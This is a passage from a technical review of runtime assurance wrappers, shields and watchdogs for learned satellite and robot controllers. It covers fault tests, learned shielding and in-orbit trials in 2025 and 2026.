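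A complete safety argument has to establish six conditions, and if any one fails, the satellite can break a limit. The satellite in the earlier eclipse example is 15 minutes from the shadow with 45 Wh in its battery. If it charges until then, it enters the shadow with 55 Wh and reaches sunrise with 20 Wh, exactly the minimum. Its policy selects imaging instead. In each row of the table, one condition fails and the other five hold.

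| Condition | How it fails | Battery at sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor computes its rule correctly | A bug makes it use the time to sunrise instead of the time to shadow, so it allows every image | 10 Wh |
| The fallback is safe | It turns the panels to the Sun but leaves the camera on, so the battery gains 30 W instead of 40 W | 17.5 Wh |
| The wrapper switches while the satellite can still recover | The rule orders charging only below 40 Wh, at any point in the orbit, so it allows every image | 10 Wh |
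| The delay stays within a known bound | An unfinished action holds up charging for six minutes | 16 Wh |
| The state estimate is sound | The battery gauge reads 5 Wh too high, so the wrapper allows two images | 16 Wh |
| Control returns to the policy only after a check | The wrapper hands back control after ten minutes, and the policy takes images until the shadow | about 17 Wh |

Formal tools are good at finding bugs like those in the first row. Gross cites Mars Climate Orbiter as an example, which NASA lost because its ground software mixed English and metric units. SpeAR can check units, although the version Gross used made mistakes with complicated ones.

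The CubeSat proof establishes the first three conditions for its two wheel limits. It assumes the fourth and fifth, and the sixth does not apply because the wrapper never returns control.

Engineers can often cover delays and sensor errors by adding a margin. In the example, a gauge error of up to 5 Wh raises the charging threshold by 5 Wh, and a delay of up to six minutes raises it by another 4 Wh. These margins reduce imaging. With 51 Wh at the fifteen-minute mark, the original wrapper allowed three images, but one with both margins would allow none.

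### Computing the recoverable set during operation

The recoverable set for a spacecraft turning with limited torque has no formula as simple as the battery threshold. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) combines a small safe set computed in advance with predictions the wrapper makes as it runs.

They tested the method on ASTROS, a Georgia Tech platform that turns on a nearly frictionless air bearing by firing gas thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 18 feet away. The wrapper had to keep the laser at least 5 degrees from the ring's centre, and its fallback turned the platform away from the ring.

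The set computed in advance is called the terminal set. Once the platform is inside, the fallback can keep it there forever, despite disturbance torques of up to 0.02 newton-metres about each axis. Abate and colleagues defined the set as V(*x*) ≤ 17.1, where V is a quadratic function of the platform's direction and turning rates. To prove that no disturbance within that limit could push the platform out of the set, they used sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares.

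The terminal set is much smaller than the recoverable set, so ten times a second the ASTROS wrapper also checks whether the fallback could bring the platform back to it:

1. It computes every state that the platform could reach in the next 0.6 seconds if the joystick command stayed the same.
2. It continues the prediction for 15 seconds with the fallback in control.
3. It passes the command if the laser stays out of the forbidden cone throughout and the prediction ends entirely inside the terminal set. Otherwise, it applies the fallback.

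Each prediction consists of 156 sets of possible states, one for every tenth of a second. To save time, the wrapper encloses each set in a box and tracks only the lowest and highest values of five quantities, two for the platform's direction and three for its rotation. To compute each highest value, it uses the values inside the box, and the disturbance, that would raise that quantity fastest, and it does the opposite for each lowest value. The platform's real state then stays inside the boxes, provided that the model and its disturbance bounds are right. Computing all 156 boxes takes about 1 millisecond, a hundredth of the time between control updates.

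Boxes can become so large that the wrapper rejects safe commands. Abate and colleagues obtained much smaller boxes by tracking angular momentum instead of turning rates.

In the experiment, the wrapper overrode the person's unsafe commands and the laser never entered the cone. The fallback took control at 22.5 seconds into the run, and the prediction guaranteed that the platform would return to the terminal set within 11 seconds.

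The guarantee has two gaps. First, the prediction starts from a single estimated state, so it does not account for sensor error, although the method could do so by starting from a box of possible states. Second, the check assumes that the fallback takes over after 0.6 seconds, but the fallback may have to act at the next update, after 0.1 seconds. The platform could in principle be recoverable at 0.6 seconds but not at 0.1 seconds, so a complete proof would have to cover both times.

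The same approach would suit a battery when the satellite's power use is uncertain. If the satellite in the eclipse example might draw up to 5% more than its usual 60 W in the shadow, it could use up to 1.75 Wh extra. The wrapper would have to raise its threshold by that amount, which is nearly the 2 Wh of margin that one image uses.

### Searching for the least restrictive rule

Even a perfectly computed recoverable set can lead to unnecessary overrides. Suppose a policy commands a quick turn that swings the camera past the Sun. The camera is safe if the policy finishes the turn, but if the fallback took over halfway and braked, the camera would stop while pointing at the Sun. A rule based on the recoverable set blocks the turn because the fallback could not safely take over in the middle.

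Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, proved with a small abstract example that such a rule can be safe without being optimal. They set out to find the rule that uses the fallback as little as safety permits. At each step *t*, a switching rule chooses a controller *cₜ* based on the state *sₜ*. The best rule maximises

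Σ γ*ᵗ* *r*(*sₜ*, *cₜ*),

provided that the system never enters an unsafe state. Here γ is the discount factor, and *r* is 1 when the primary controller acts and 0 when the fallback does.

So that ordinary reinforcement learning can find this rule, Miller and colleagues put safety into the reward, replacing the reward in every unsafe state with

*p* = −*r*_max / (γ*ⁿ*(1 − γ)),

where *r*_max is the largest reward for one step and *n* is the number of states. A system can never earn more than *r*_max/(1 − γ) in total. If its behaviour is deterministic and the rule depends only on the current state, it either reaches an unsafe state within *n* steps or never does, because by then it must have returned to an earlier state and started to repeat itself. Discounting therefore shrinks the penalty by less than a factor of γ*ⁿ*, and a single violation outweighs everything the system could earn. Any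 rule of this kind with a total reward of zero or more must be safe.

The formula is impractical for a detailed model. With a million states and the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues replaced *n* with the length of a training run, usually 400 steps, which gives a penalty of about 1,500. The argument then covers only violations within a run of that length.

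They trained neural networks to switch between controllers in five simulated problems, none of them involving spacecraft. In each, one or more vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it. They compared the networks with a conventional rule that predicts where the vehicle could go and switches if it might become unsafe. The table shows the average share of time the primary controller was in use over 100 random runs.

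| Problem | Learned switching | Conventional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader around circles | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft flying among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

No run in this comparison broke a safety limit. The learned rule let the primary controller act far more often than the conventional rule did in three problems and less often in two. An optimal rule would let it act at least as often as any other safe rule, so training had not found the optimum in those two problems, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. The learned rule took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, whereas the conventional one took almost 900 milliseconds for the four-vehicle formation.

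There are two serious objections to using this method on a satellite. First, the switch is itself a neural network with at least half a million parameters. The theorem does not show that training has found a safe rule, so the evidence comes from tests, and 100 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. Second, the rule is less restrictive partly because it relies on what the primary controller will do next, such as finishing the turn past the Sun. If engineers retrain that controller, they have to check the switching rule again, which the CubeSat proof makes unnecessary.

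Time under the primary controller may also be the wrong thing to maximise. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the following car for keeping its position, the primary controller acted only 5.6% of the time, and the car stayed slightly closer to the leader on average. An imaging satellite's switch could similarly be rewarded for images. It could then learn to charge where there are no targets, unlike the shields in the 90-orbit tests. But the switch would then be a second image scheduler, as hard to verify as the first.

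### Chatter and the return of control

The CubeSat wrapper never gives control back, while the ASTROS wrapper returns it as soon as its check passes. A permanent lockout would be a poor choice for imaging. In the 90-orbit tests, even the least intrusive shield corrected about 1.5% of the nominal policy's actions, so a lockout would probably have removed that policy early in the six-day mission.

Returning control immediately can cause chatter, as it did with one of the wrappers in the 2021 docking comparison. In an invented example, a wrapper refuses any image that would take a wheel above 70% of its top speed. Each image adds 2 percentage points to the wheel speed, and each minute of desaturation removes 6. The satellite needs 2 minutes to turn to the orientation for desaturation and another 2 to turn back.

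If control returns after one minute, the wheel is at 64%, and three images later it is back at 70%. The wrapper can instead use a hold time, which keeps the fallback in charge for a minimum period, or a separate return threshold, such as 40%. The table compares the three over 45 images:

| When control returns | Activations | Length of each | Total desaturation | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
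| After one minute | 15 | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| After a hold time of three minutes | 5 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| When the wheel is down to 40% | 3 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |

The wheels need the same amount of desaturation in every case. If the satellite does more of it at once, it spends far less time turning back and forth, but each interruption is longer. Including the turns, the satellite stops imaging for 9 minutes with the return threshold and for 5 minutes when control returns after one minute. If the wrapper intervenes just before an 8-minute pass over a group of cities, the satellite misses all of them with the longer interruption but has 3 minutes left for imaging with the shorter one.

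A hold time should apply only to the fallback. If the wrapper also guaranteed the policy three minutes of control each time the fallback ended, it could not stop a dangerous command during that time. Hold times can also conflict when a satellite has more than one fallback. If the wrapper must finish five minutes of desaturation with the panels facing away from the Sun, it may start charging too late for the next eclipse.

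## Tests in which the spacecraft differs from its model

A wrapper's guarantee applies to the model engineers used to build the wrapper, such as the power budget behind the eclipse threshold or a safety MDP computed from a simulator. In orbit, batteries lose capacity, solar panels darken and wheel bearings wear, so the satellite gradually stops matching that model.

In the earlier eclipse example, the satellite has 45 Wh fifteen minutes before the shadow, which is exactly its charging threshold, and its minimum is 20 Wh. In each faulty case below, the wrapper applies the same rule correctly.

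| Fault | Battery entering the shadow | Battery at sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 Wh | 20 Wh |
| A worn wheel bearing raises power use by 10 W | 52.5 Wh | 11.7 Wh |
| A weak wheel makes the turn to the Sun take ten minutes | 48.3 Wh | 13.3 Wh |
| The battery's capacity has fallen from 100 Wh to 60 Wh | 37 Wh | 2 Wh |

The last row assumes that the rule uses percentages. The gauge still reads 45%, but this is now only 27 Wh.

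With the worn bearing, the threshold should have been 53 Wh, which is easy to calculate once someone has measured the extra power use. Changing the threshold does not help with some other faults. If the battery could hold only 50 Wh, for example, no threshold would protect the satellite, because it needs 55 Wh at the start of the shadow.

### Reaction wheel faults

In *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling* (January 2025), Nagano and Schaub tested how an imaging policy performs under such faults. Their simulated satellite closely resembles the one in the 90-orbit tests. It has four reaction wheels, three at right angles to one another and a tilted spare. The policy had trained without faults. Each run lasted three orbits, with the fault present from the start, and they did 50 runs for each of seven request counts.

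A shield was active in every run. It forced charging below 25% charge and desaturation above 70% wheel speed.

| Fault | Severities tested | Imaging | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel stops responding | each of the four wheels | most images fail | much lower for two of the wheels |
| Limited power to a wheel | 0.001 to 10 W | gradual decline | much lower at 0.01 W or less |
| Extra friction in a wheel | 10 to 1,000 times normal | gradual decline, severe from 400 times | lower from 400 times |
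| Faulty wheel-speed sensor | switched off, or stuck at its first reading | slight decline | slightly lower |
| Reduced battery capacity | 10% to 90% of normal | gradual decline | much lower at 40% or less |

An unresponsive wheel was most harmful when it was one of the two that turn the camera along or across the satellite's track. Charging then often failed too. The shield could still command this fallback, but the satellite needed the unresponsive wheel to turn its panels to the Sun.

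The satellite's specifications suggest why some of the other faults have such clear thresholds. Normal friction in a wheel is 0.0005 newton-metres, and the motor's maximum torque is 0.2 newton-metres. When friction reaches 400 times its normal level, the motor has no torque left to speed up the wheel.

The battery threshold has a similar explanation. At 40% of its normal capacity, the battery holds 64 Wh. If the shield measures charge as a fraction of that, it commands charging when 16 Wh remain. The satellite's basic systems use about 12 Wh in a 35-minute eclipse, which leaves only 4 Wh for the wheels and camera. At this capacity, 98% of the failures happened in eclipse.

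### Attempts to make the policy cope

One possible remedy is curriculum learning, in which the policy trains on a satellite that gets steadily worse. In *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested this without a shield on a satellite that scanned the ground below. They halved its battery capacity, cut the efficiency of its solar panels by a quarter, tripled the external torque and ran it for about 355 orbits.

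More than 40% of the satellites failed with policies from ordinary three-orbit training. The best curriculum, combined with longer training runs, reduced this to under 10%, but every training method had at least one failure. When a curriculum varied only the battery, the wheels usually caused most of the remaining failures, so a policy may not become robust to conditions that its training left out.

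Later in 2025, Nagano and Schaub, in *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, used a curriculum-trained policy as their starting point. During its training, the battery shrank from 160 to 64 Wh and the outside torque grew fortyfold. This policy also did badly with an unresponsive wheel, losing roughly 70% or more of its reward. They tried several remedies:

- **Training with the fault.** A wheel failed in half of the training runs, but the policy received no information about it. More satellites survived, but the policy took fewer images, especially on healthy satellites, because it charged so often.
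- **Adding memory.** A network that remembers past observations might infer that a wheel has failed. This one had barely learned to charge after 30 million training steps.
- **Reporting the fault to the policy.** Both imaging and survival improved. Imaging improved more when the policy received the number of the failed wheel instead of just a warning that one had failed.
- **Shutting down the failed wheel.** The satellite then turned with the other three, still using the original policy. This also helped, but a policy that knew which wheel had failed did at least as well in every case.

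Nagano and Schaub also trained a policy on milder faults, with an input that identified the affected wheel but not how it was affected. This policy usually took more images than the curriculum-trained policy. But it failed more often when friction was at least 400 times normal and there were many requests, probably because the curriculum-trained policy was more cautious. They warn that no training can include every possible fault, and that a policy may adapt to common faults at the expense of rare ones.

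The same shield was active in all of these fault tests, so the two studies don't show how much it helped once something had broken. They also don't report how often it acted. The only test without the shield used a healthy satellite, and 1 of its 350 runs failed, compared with none of the 350 runs with the shield.

None of the remedies changed the shield. Policies with information about the unresponsive wheel learned that desaturation did little, because the satellite could not unload that wheel's momentum. If the wheel were spinning above 70% of its maximum speed, the shield would still keep commanding desaturation, and the satellite would lose imaging and charging time to a fallback that no longer worked.

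### A shield learned from data

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* instead assumes that engineers do not know how the satellite behaves and must learn it from data. Its method puts upper and lower bounds on each transition probability, so the guarantee covers the real system and not only an approximate model.

Reed and Lahijanian begin with recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action and the state one minute later. For the satellite, they use 125,000 transitions per mode. Each state has six quantities: battery charge, wheel speed, the turning rate about each of three axes, and the angle between the panels and the Sun.

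They fit the data by deep kernel learning. A neural network first transforms the state, and Gaussian process regression then predicts the next state from similar examples. The regression also estimates its own error, which is larger where there are few examples. If *f* is the true behaviour and μ the prediction, a theorem gives an error bound ε such that, for each quantity,

P(|μ(*x*) − *f*(*x*, *a*)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

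where δ is a small chance of being wrong. The theorem assumes that *f* is smooth and that engineers can put a limit on how complicated it is.

The next step divides the range of each quantity into bands, giving 51,450 states. Suppose one band covers charges from 30% to 32%, and a minute of imaging uses 1 percentage point of charge, with a learning error of up to 0.2 points. The satellite ends the minute between 28.8% and 31.2%, a range that spans two bands. The band it reaches depends on where in the original band it started. The 2024 safety MDP would have averaged over the starting points and might have given each outcome a 50% probability. The interval model allows each probability to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

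The shield assumes the worst values within these intervals. If an action has between a 1% and an 8% chance of breaking a limit, the shield counts it as 8% and blocks the action under a 5% threshold. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Allow every action in every state.
2. Compute each state's risk of a violation, assuming the worst transition probabilities and a policy that always picks the most dangerous action still allowed.
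3. Remove every action whose risk is 5% or more. If this would leave a state with no actions, keep the least risky one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 2 corrects a weakness of the Q-Optimal shield, which assumes that the satellite will behave as safely as possible after the current action. With this correction, the guarantee holds for any policy that obeys the shield, provided that the satellite starts in a state whose final risk is below 5%.

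### Unverified states and perfect survival

The satellite's specification was to keep the charge above 20% and the wheel speed within a limit for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the model's states. In another 20.4%, about 10,500 states, it could not guarantee this for any action. The remaining 20% probably break a limit already, since charges below 20% would make up a fifth of the states if the charge range were divided evenly.

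Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random. All of them stayed safe for ten orbits with the shield, but all failed sooner without it.

This is compatible with the unverified states for several reasons. A state is unverified if the worst-case risk of every action is at least 5%, but the true risk may be far lower, because wide bands and learning errors inflate the worst case. The shield also still imposes the least risky action in these states, which may well be charging. The 20.4% is a share of the model's states, not of flying time, and many of the unverified states may combine conditions that rarely occur together, such as fast rotation about all three axes.

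The formal guarantee alone cannot explain why the spacecraft survived every run, because a 5% risk in every two-minute period would almost certainly lead to a violation within ten orbits. The true risks must have been much lower than the guarantee allows, although a thousand runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

The test also did not include a satellite that differs from its model, because both the training data and the test runs came from the Basilisk simulator. To learn from a real satellite, engineers would need 125,000 minutes (87 days) of data per mode, some of it collected with the battery nearly empty, and they would need new data after every fault. Building the interval model took 17 hours of computing, but deriving the shield from it took less than five minutes.

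Because the satellites acted at random, the experiment gives no indication of how much imaging the shield would cost a trained policy.

### Updating the model during operation

A shield that updates its model as the system runs could react sooner to a fault. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose hidden properties, such as mass or friction, vary. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

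*b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + *b*₂*g*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *b_k* *g_k*(*s*, *a*),

where each *g* is a small network trained in advance. Only the weights *b* change during operation. The system recalculates them by fitting its latest observations, which takes little computing.

The shield also adds a margin based on its recent forecast errors, using the statistical method of conformal prediction. If it has made 99 forecasts and is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. For a battery forecast, that might add 3 Wh to the charging threshold. In the tests, this approach balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives, including on robots with properties outside the training range.

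Such a shield could measure the extra 10 W on the satellite with the worn bearing and raise its threshold to 53 Wh. But it needs data collected after the fault, so a bearing that failed just before an eclipse could still leave the battery too low at the next sunrise.

### A walking robot in unfamiliar surroundings

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested a filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. The obstacles differed from those in training, but the robot was the same, so the experiment tests how a policy handles new surroundings, not how a filter performs when its model of the robot is wrong.

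The filter's fallback is to stop. Before each command, the filter predicts the stopping manoeuvre over four seconds and checks 20 moments along it against 120 laser distance readings. This gives 2,400 safety margins *cᵢ*, and solving for a command that satisfies them all separately is slow. The filter instead combines them, along with a few other conditions, using a smooth minimum,

−(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κ*cᵢ*),

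where κ sets how closely it follows the true minimum. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is zero or more, every margin is too. With only one condition left, a simple formula gives the nearest safe command. This takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 for the separate conditions.

The filter was on during training, and the learning algorithm accounted for how the filter would change each command. The policy also received a small penalty for corrections. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal with the filter on, in 500 simulated runs per layout.

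| Obstacle layout | Full method | No penalty for corrections | Learning ignores how the filter changes commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.8% |
| Moderately different | 88.6% | 94.4% | 41.6% |
| Very different | 61.4% | 76.2% | 6.2% |

The correction penalty helped only in the layout most like the training layouts. A policy that learns to avoid corrections in familiar conditions may therefore do worse in unfamiliar ones, although the imaging satellites in the August 2026 study benefited from a similar penalty.

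On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 73.3% of 30 runs on the first layout and 76.7% of 30 runs on the second. Most of the other methods did far worse, especially on the second layout.

In the most unfamiliar simulated layout, 38.6% of runs ended in a collision or a fall even with the filter on. The safety theorem assumes a simplified robot, continuous checks and a laser scan that includes every obstacle. The real filter checks ten times a second and cannot account for obstacles hidden behind others or for a stumble.

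These results come from systems very different from an imaging satellite. A walking robot, like the simulated robot car in Oh and colleagues' experiments, can usually make itself safe by stopping, but a satellite's filter would have to look ahead through an eclipse instead of four seconds.

### Wrong state estimates

Even an accurate model makes wrong predictions if the wrapper starts it from the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proposes replacing the single state estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. For example, if a battery gauge reads 48 Wh but the set runs from 44 to 52 Wh, the action must be allowable even at 44 Wh. The paper's case study was an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway.

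In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out that such a guarantee may fail if the policy visits different states from those in the calibration data. They instead estimate how likely each reading is in each true state, with an interval around every probability. After each reading, the shield updates the probabilities of the possible states. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability, wherever the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

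Suppose a wheel has a 90% chance of being at normal speed and a 10% chance of being near its limit, and a slew is acceptable only at normal speed. The sensor reads "normal" 95% to 99% of the time when the speed really is normal, and 2% to 10% of the time when the wheel is near its limit. After one "normal" reading, the probability that the speed is normal is at least

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 98.8%.

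A shield that requires 98% allows the slew, and one that requires 99% blocks it.

The method assumes that the system's dynamics are known exactly, so it does not help with a worn bearing. It also needs a lot of computation. The version with a guarantee worked on small models, but for the largest ones Scarbro and Mangal had to use a sampling version without the guarantee.

A broken sensor can defeat the shield too. If the wheel-speed sensor is stuck on "normal", it gives that reading 100% of the time near the limit, far outside the 2% to 10% interval. The shield treats each repeated reading as new evidence and raises its estimate of the probability that the wheel is fine.

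### Faults that affect both the policy and the wrapper

In the first fault study, a stuck wheel-speed sensor could have disabled part of the shield. Every run started with the wheels at no more than 900 revolutions per minute, and the shield acted at 1,050. A reading stuck at its starting value would therefore never trigger the shield, however fast the wheel was turning. If the policy uses the same reading, that reading would not prompt it to slow the wheel either.

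Nagano and Schaub report that faulty readings occasionally prevented desaturation when it was needed, but few satellites failed. The satellites could still aim their cameras because the steering software commands torque and does not depend on measured wheel speed. In their follow-up study, no satellite with the curriculum-trained policy failed because of this fault. But the runs lasted only three orbits, and a longer mission would give the wheels more time to reach their limit.

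An independent estimate of each wheel's speed would help, and the satellite's computer could make one from its record of the torque it has commanded. A large difference between the estimate and the sensor reading would suggest a fault, and the wrapper could then use the higher of the two speeds. A watchdog that detects unfamiliar situations could also make the wrapper more conservative.

Nagano and Schaub assumed that the satellite had correctly identified the failed wheel when they reported it to the policy or shut it down. Shutting down a healthy wheel by mistake would leave only two of the four working, and a satellite needs three to turn freely in every direction.

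## Learned controllers and their safeguards in orbit, 2025 and 2026

The fault tests described so far took place in simulation or, for the walking robot, on the ground. Learned controllers also ran on real spacecraft in 2025 and 2026, with very different safeguards. One safeguard could shut the network down immediately, while others could only record what they would have done. None of the teams has published how many images it lost because of its safeguards.

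| Spacecraft | What the learned part did | What could override it | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force CubeSat, 2026 | chose pointing directions | no RTA, because the guardrails ran in shadow mode | none possible |
| InnoCube, 2025 | set reaction wheel torques | a monitor that could shut the network off | no shutdowns |
| Moon-tracking CubeSat, 2025–26 | found the Moon in images | only general protections, such as safe mode | none reported |
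| LIME CubeSat, by 2025 | suggested charging, desaturating or drifting | no override needed, because the policy had no authority | none possible |
| Carruthers observatory, since 2025 | writes schedules on the ground | a mask during planning, then two teams of people | mask blocks about 90% of options |
| NOVI satellite, 2026 | proposed commands, including imaging | software that approved each command | rejections not published |

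### The Air Force CubeSat

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested a neural network on a 6U CubeSat. AFRL (2026) announced on July 28 that the network had controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. In October, Hobbs and colleagues used the flight as the case study for their framework on testing spacecraft autonomy.

The network had to keep a sensor pointed in a set direction relative to the orbit, and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It output a series of orientations rather than wheel commands, and the satellite's ordinary attitude controller carried out each turn. A bad decision by the network could still point the sensor at the Sun.

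The sensor counted as on target if it pointed within 30 degrees of the mission direction, and it also had to point at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the satellite circles the Earth, the Sun moves in the orbital frame and can come close to the mission direction. If the Sun is *s* degrees from that direction, an on-target sensor can point at most *s* + 30 degrees away from the Sun, so both requirements can hold only when *s* is at least 15. With the Sun 10 degrees from the mission direction, for example, an on-target sensor can point at most 40 degrees away from the Sun, so the network can meet only one of the two requirements.

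### Ten runs on the flight processor

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations with textbook equations of motion, including searches for situations where the network would fail. They then moved to a more detailed Basilisk model of the satellite.

The next stage was processor-in-the-loop testing. The network ran on the same type of processor as the spacecraft's, connected to a separate computer that simulated the satellite. Each command changed the simulated satellite's orientation, which became part of the network's next input. Many traditional tests instead play recorded data into the software. They can show that the code runs on time, but not where a series of decisions leads, because the recording does not change in response to the software's commands.

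Ten of these runs revealed two problems. The network was sending new orientations before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the team made it send them less often. They also found an error in the calculation of the commanded orientations.

For the last stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, the team added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove a set of reaction wheels, and did eight runs. Even if all eight succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Runs on real equipment are good at exposing faulty connections and timing, but only the simulations are numerous enough to provide much evidence about rare failures.

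The framework also includes tests in which robots imitate a spacecraft's motion, but the team skipped these, mainly because the flight did not test sensing or image recognition.

After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues repeated the simulation, processor and hardware tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions. The results closely matched the flight. The satellite's orientation in the tests usually differed from its orientation in flight by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences while it was settling after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulators represent the satellite well, but matching a flight afterwards is easier than forecasting it. Hobbs and colleagues consider an exact forecast nearly impossible, because nobody can know the satellite's starting state precisely enough in advance.

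### A warning six minutes early

In flight, the network kept the sensor on target until the Sun came too close, then turned the sensor away. The sensor left the 30-degree zone around the mission direction at about 1,250 seconds. It stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout.

Hobbs and colleagues regard this as correct behavior. Better behavior may have been possible, depending on how close the Sun came to the mission direction. Within 15 degrees, no controller could have met both requirements, but at 20 degrees a less cautious one could have stayed on target. If the sensor had been a camera, it would have missed any target in the mission direction from that point on, and an activation log would not have recorded the loss because no wrapper was involved.

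The satellite also carried a watchdog called BetterNet. Unlike RTA systems, which AFRL calls guardrails, a watchdog estimates how well the network is likely to perform. To build BetterNet, engineers ran the network through many simulations and recorded the values inside its hidden layers, along with whether the satellite met both requirements. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from those values. A second score shows how unusual the current situation is compared with the simulations.

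BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor went off target. The second score stayed low, which means the situation resembled those in the simulations.

This result is encouraging, but it is only one event. Hobbs and colleagues give no alarm threshold for the watchdog, so the flight provides no false alarm rate. The conflict could also have been predicted with a short calculation before the test, because the Sun's path relative to an orbit is known long in advance. A worn wheel or an unfamiliar sensor error would be a harder test.

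AFRL intends watchdogs to let a satellite switch to a backup system. If this satellite had switched at the first sign of falling performance to a backup that pointed its panels at the Sun, it would have lost almost six minutes of good pointing. If the Sun made the two requirements incompatible, a backup that continued the mission would also have gone off target.

### What shadow mode can measure

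The watchdog and guardrails both ran in shadow mode. They received live data and computed their responses, but could not change any command. This is a cautious way to test a new wrapper, since a bug in it cannot harm the satellite. Shadow mode also shows what happens without an override. If a guardrail would have overridden a command and the satellite then stays well within its limits, the override was probably unnecessary.

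However, the number of objections in shadow mode can overstate how often the wrapper would activate if it had authority. In the earlier desaturation example, the wheel limit is 70%, each image adds 2 percentage points and each minute of desaturation removes 6. Suppose the wheel is already at 70% and the policy proposes ten images in a row. With authority, the wrapper overrides the first proposal, allows the next three and repeats this pattern, for a total of three activations. In shadow mode, the wrapper can't intervene, so the wheel climbs to 90% and the wrapper records ten objections.

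In shadow mode, the wrapper flags actions it would block but does not block them. Only the first flag therefore comes from a state that the satellite would also have reached with the wrapper in control. Shadow mode also cannot measure lost images directly, because the satellite still takes every image that the wrapper would have blocked. Engineers could estimate the loss by starting a simulation from the state recorded at the first flag and letting the wrapper override the controller from there.

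Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results to a later paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Published results therefore don't show whether the guardrails would have acted as the Sun approached.

A guardrail around this kind of network can change the requested orientation or switch to another controller, but unlike a filter that adjusts torques, it cannot directly limit torque or turning speed. Hobbs and colleagues write that such guardrails tend to intervene when they do not strictly need to.

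### LeLaR: direct control of the wheels

The network on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German CubeSat, had more authority, with a working safeguard behind it. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, report that it set the torque of each reaction wheel once a second and turned the satellite for the first time on October 30, 2025. They call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Earlier that year, on May 27, a learned policy flew the free-flying Astrobee robot inside the space station, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*.

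InnoCube's wrapper, the Safety Cage, had two parts. One capped the torque and speed of the wheels. The other, a monitor, ran alongside the controller and compared telemetry with a list of limits, such as a turning rate of 20 degrees per second about any axis. If the satellite broke a limit, the monitor would shut the controller off and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it.

The cap on wheel speed limits how fast the satellite would spin if a wheel stopped and passed all its momentum to the body. Two of the three wheels had a final cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute. If one of them stopped at that speed, the satellite would turn at about 12 degrees per second. At the wheel's physical maximum of 16,400 revolutions per minute, it would turn at about 130 degrees per second.

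Doing nothing works as a fallback for InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all four long sides and gains energy even while tumbling. A satellite that must face the Sun to charge could not rely on this fallback. The team also limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes.

The Safety Cage never shut the network off, but the wrapper probably reduced many commands on the first flight. The first network had trained with wheel accelerations of up to 336 revolutions per minute per second, and the wrapper capped them at 50. Each reduction counts as an activation by the usual definition, but Djebko and colleagues do not report how many there were.

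They then retrained the network with the new limits in the simulation. The reward penalized turning faster than 10 degrees per second, half the rate that would trigger a shutdown. The operators had recommended this margin.

The retrained network performed well even though its training simulation left out several problems with the satellite's wheels. The wheels sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, they could stop responding near zero speed, and their speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one session of seven turns, the satellite settled within 1 degree of its target on every axis each time, but it took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in a simulation of the same turns.

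InnoCube's standard controller reached the same accuracy in only three of seven turns. That comparison favors the network, because engineers had hand-tuned the standard controller for a mission that needed only 17-degree accuracy. The tests also measured orientation with gyroscopes alone, so they show how well each controller reached a relative target, not how accurately the satellite pointed at anything in the sky.

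There was no imaging task, and a few experiments without a shutdown provide little evidence of how often the Safety Cage would interrupt a longer mission.

### Steering by a picture of the Moon

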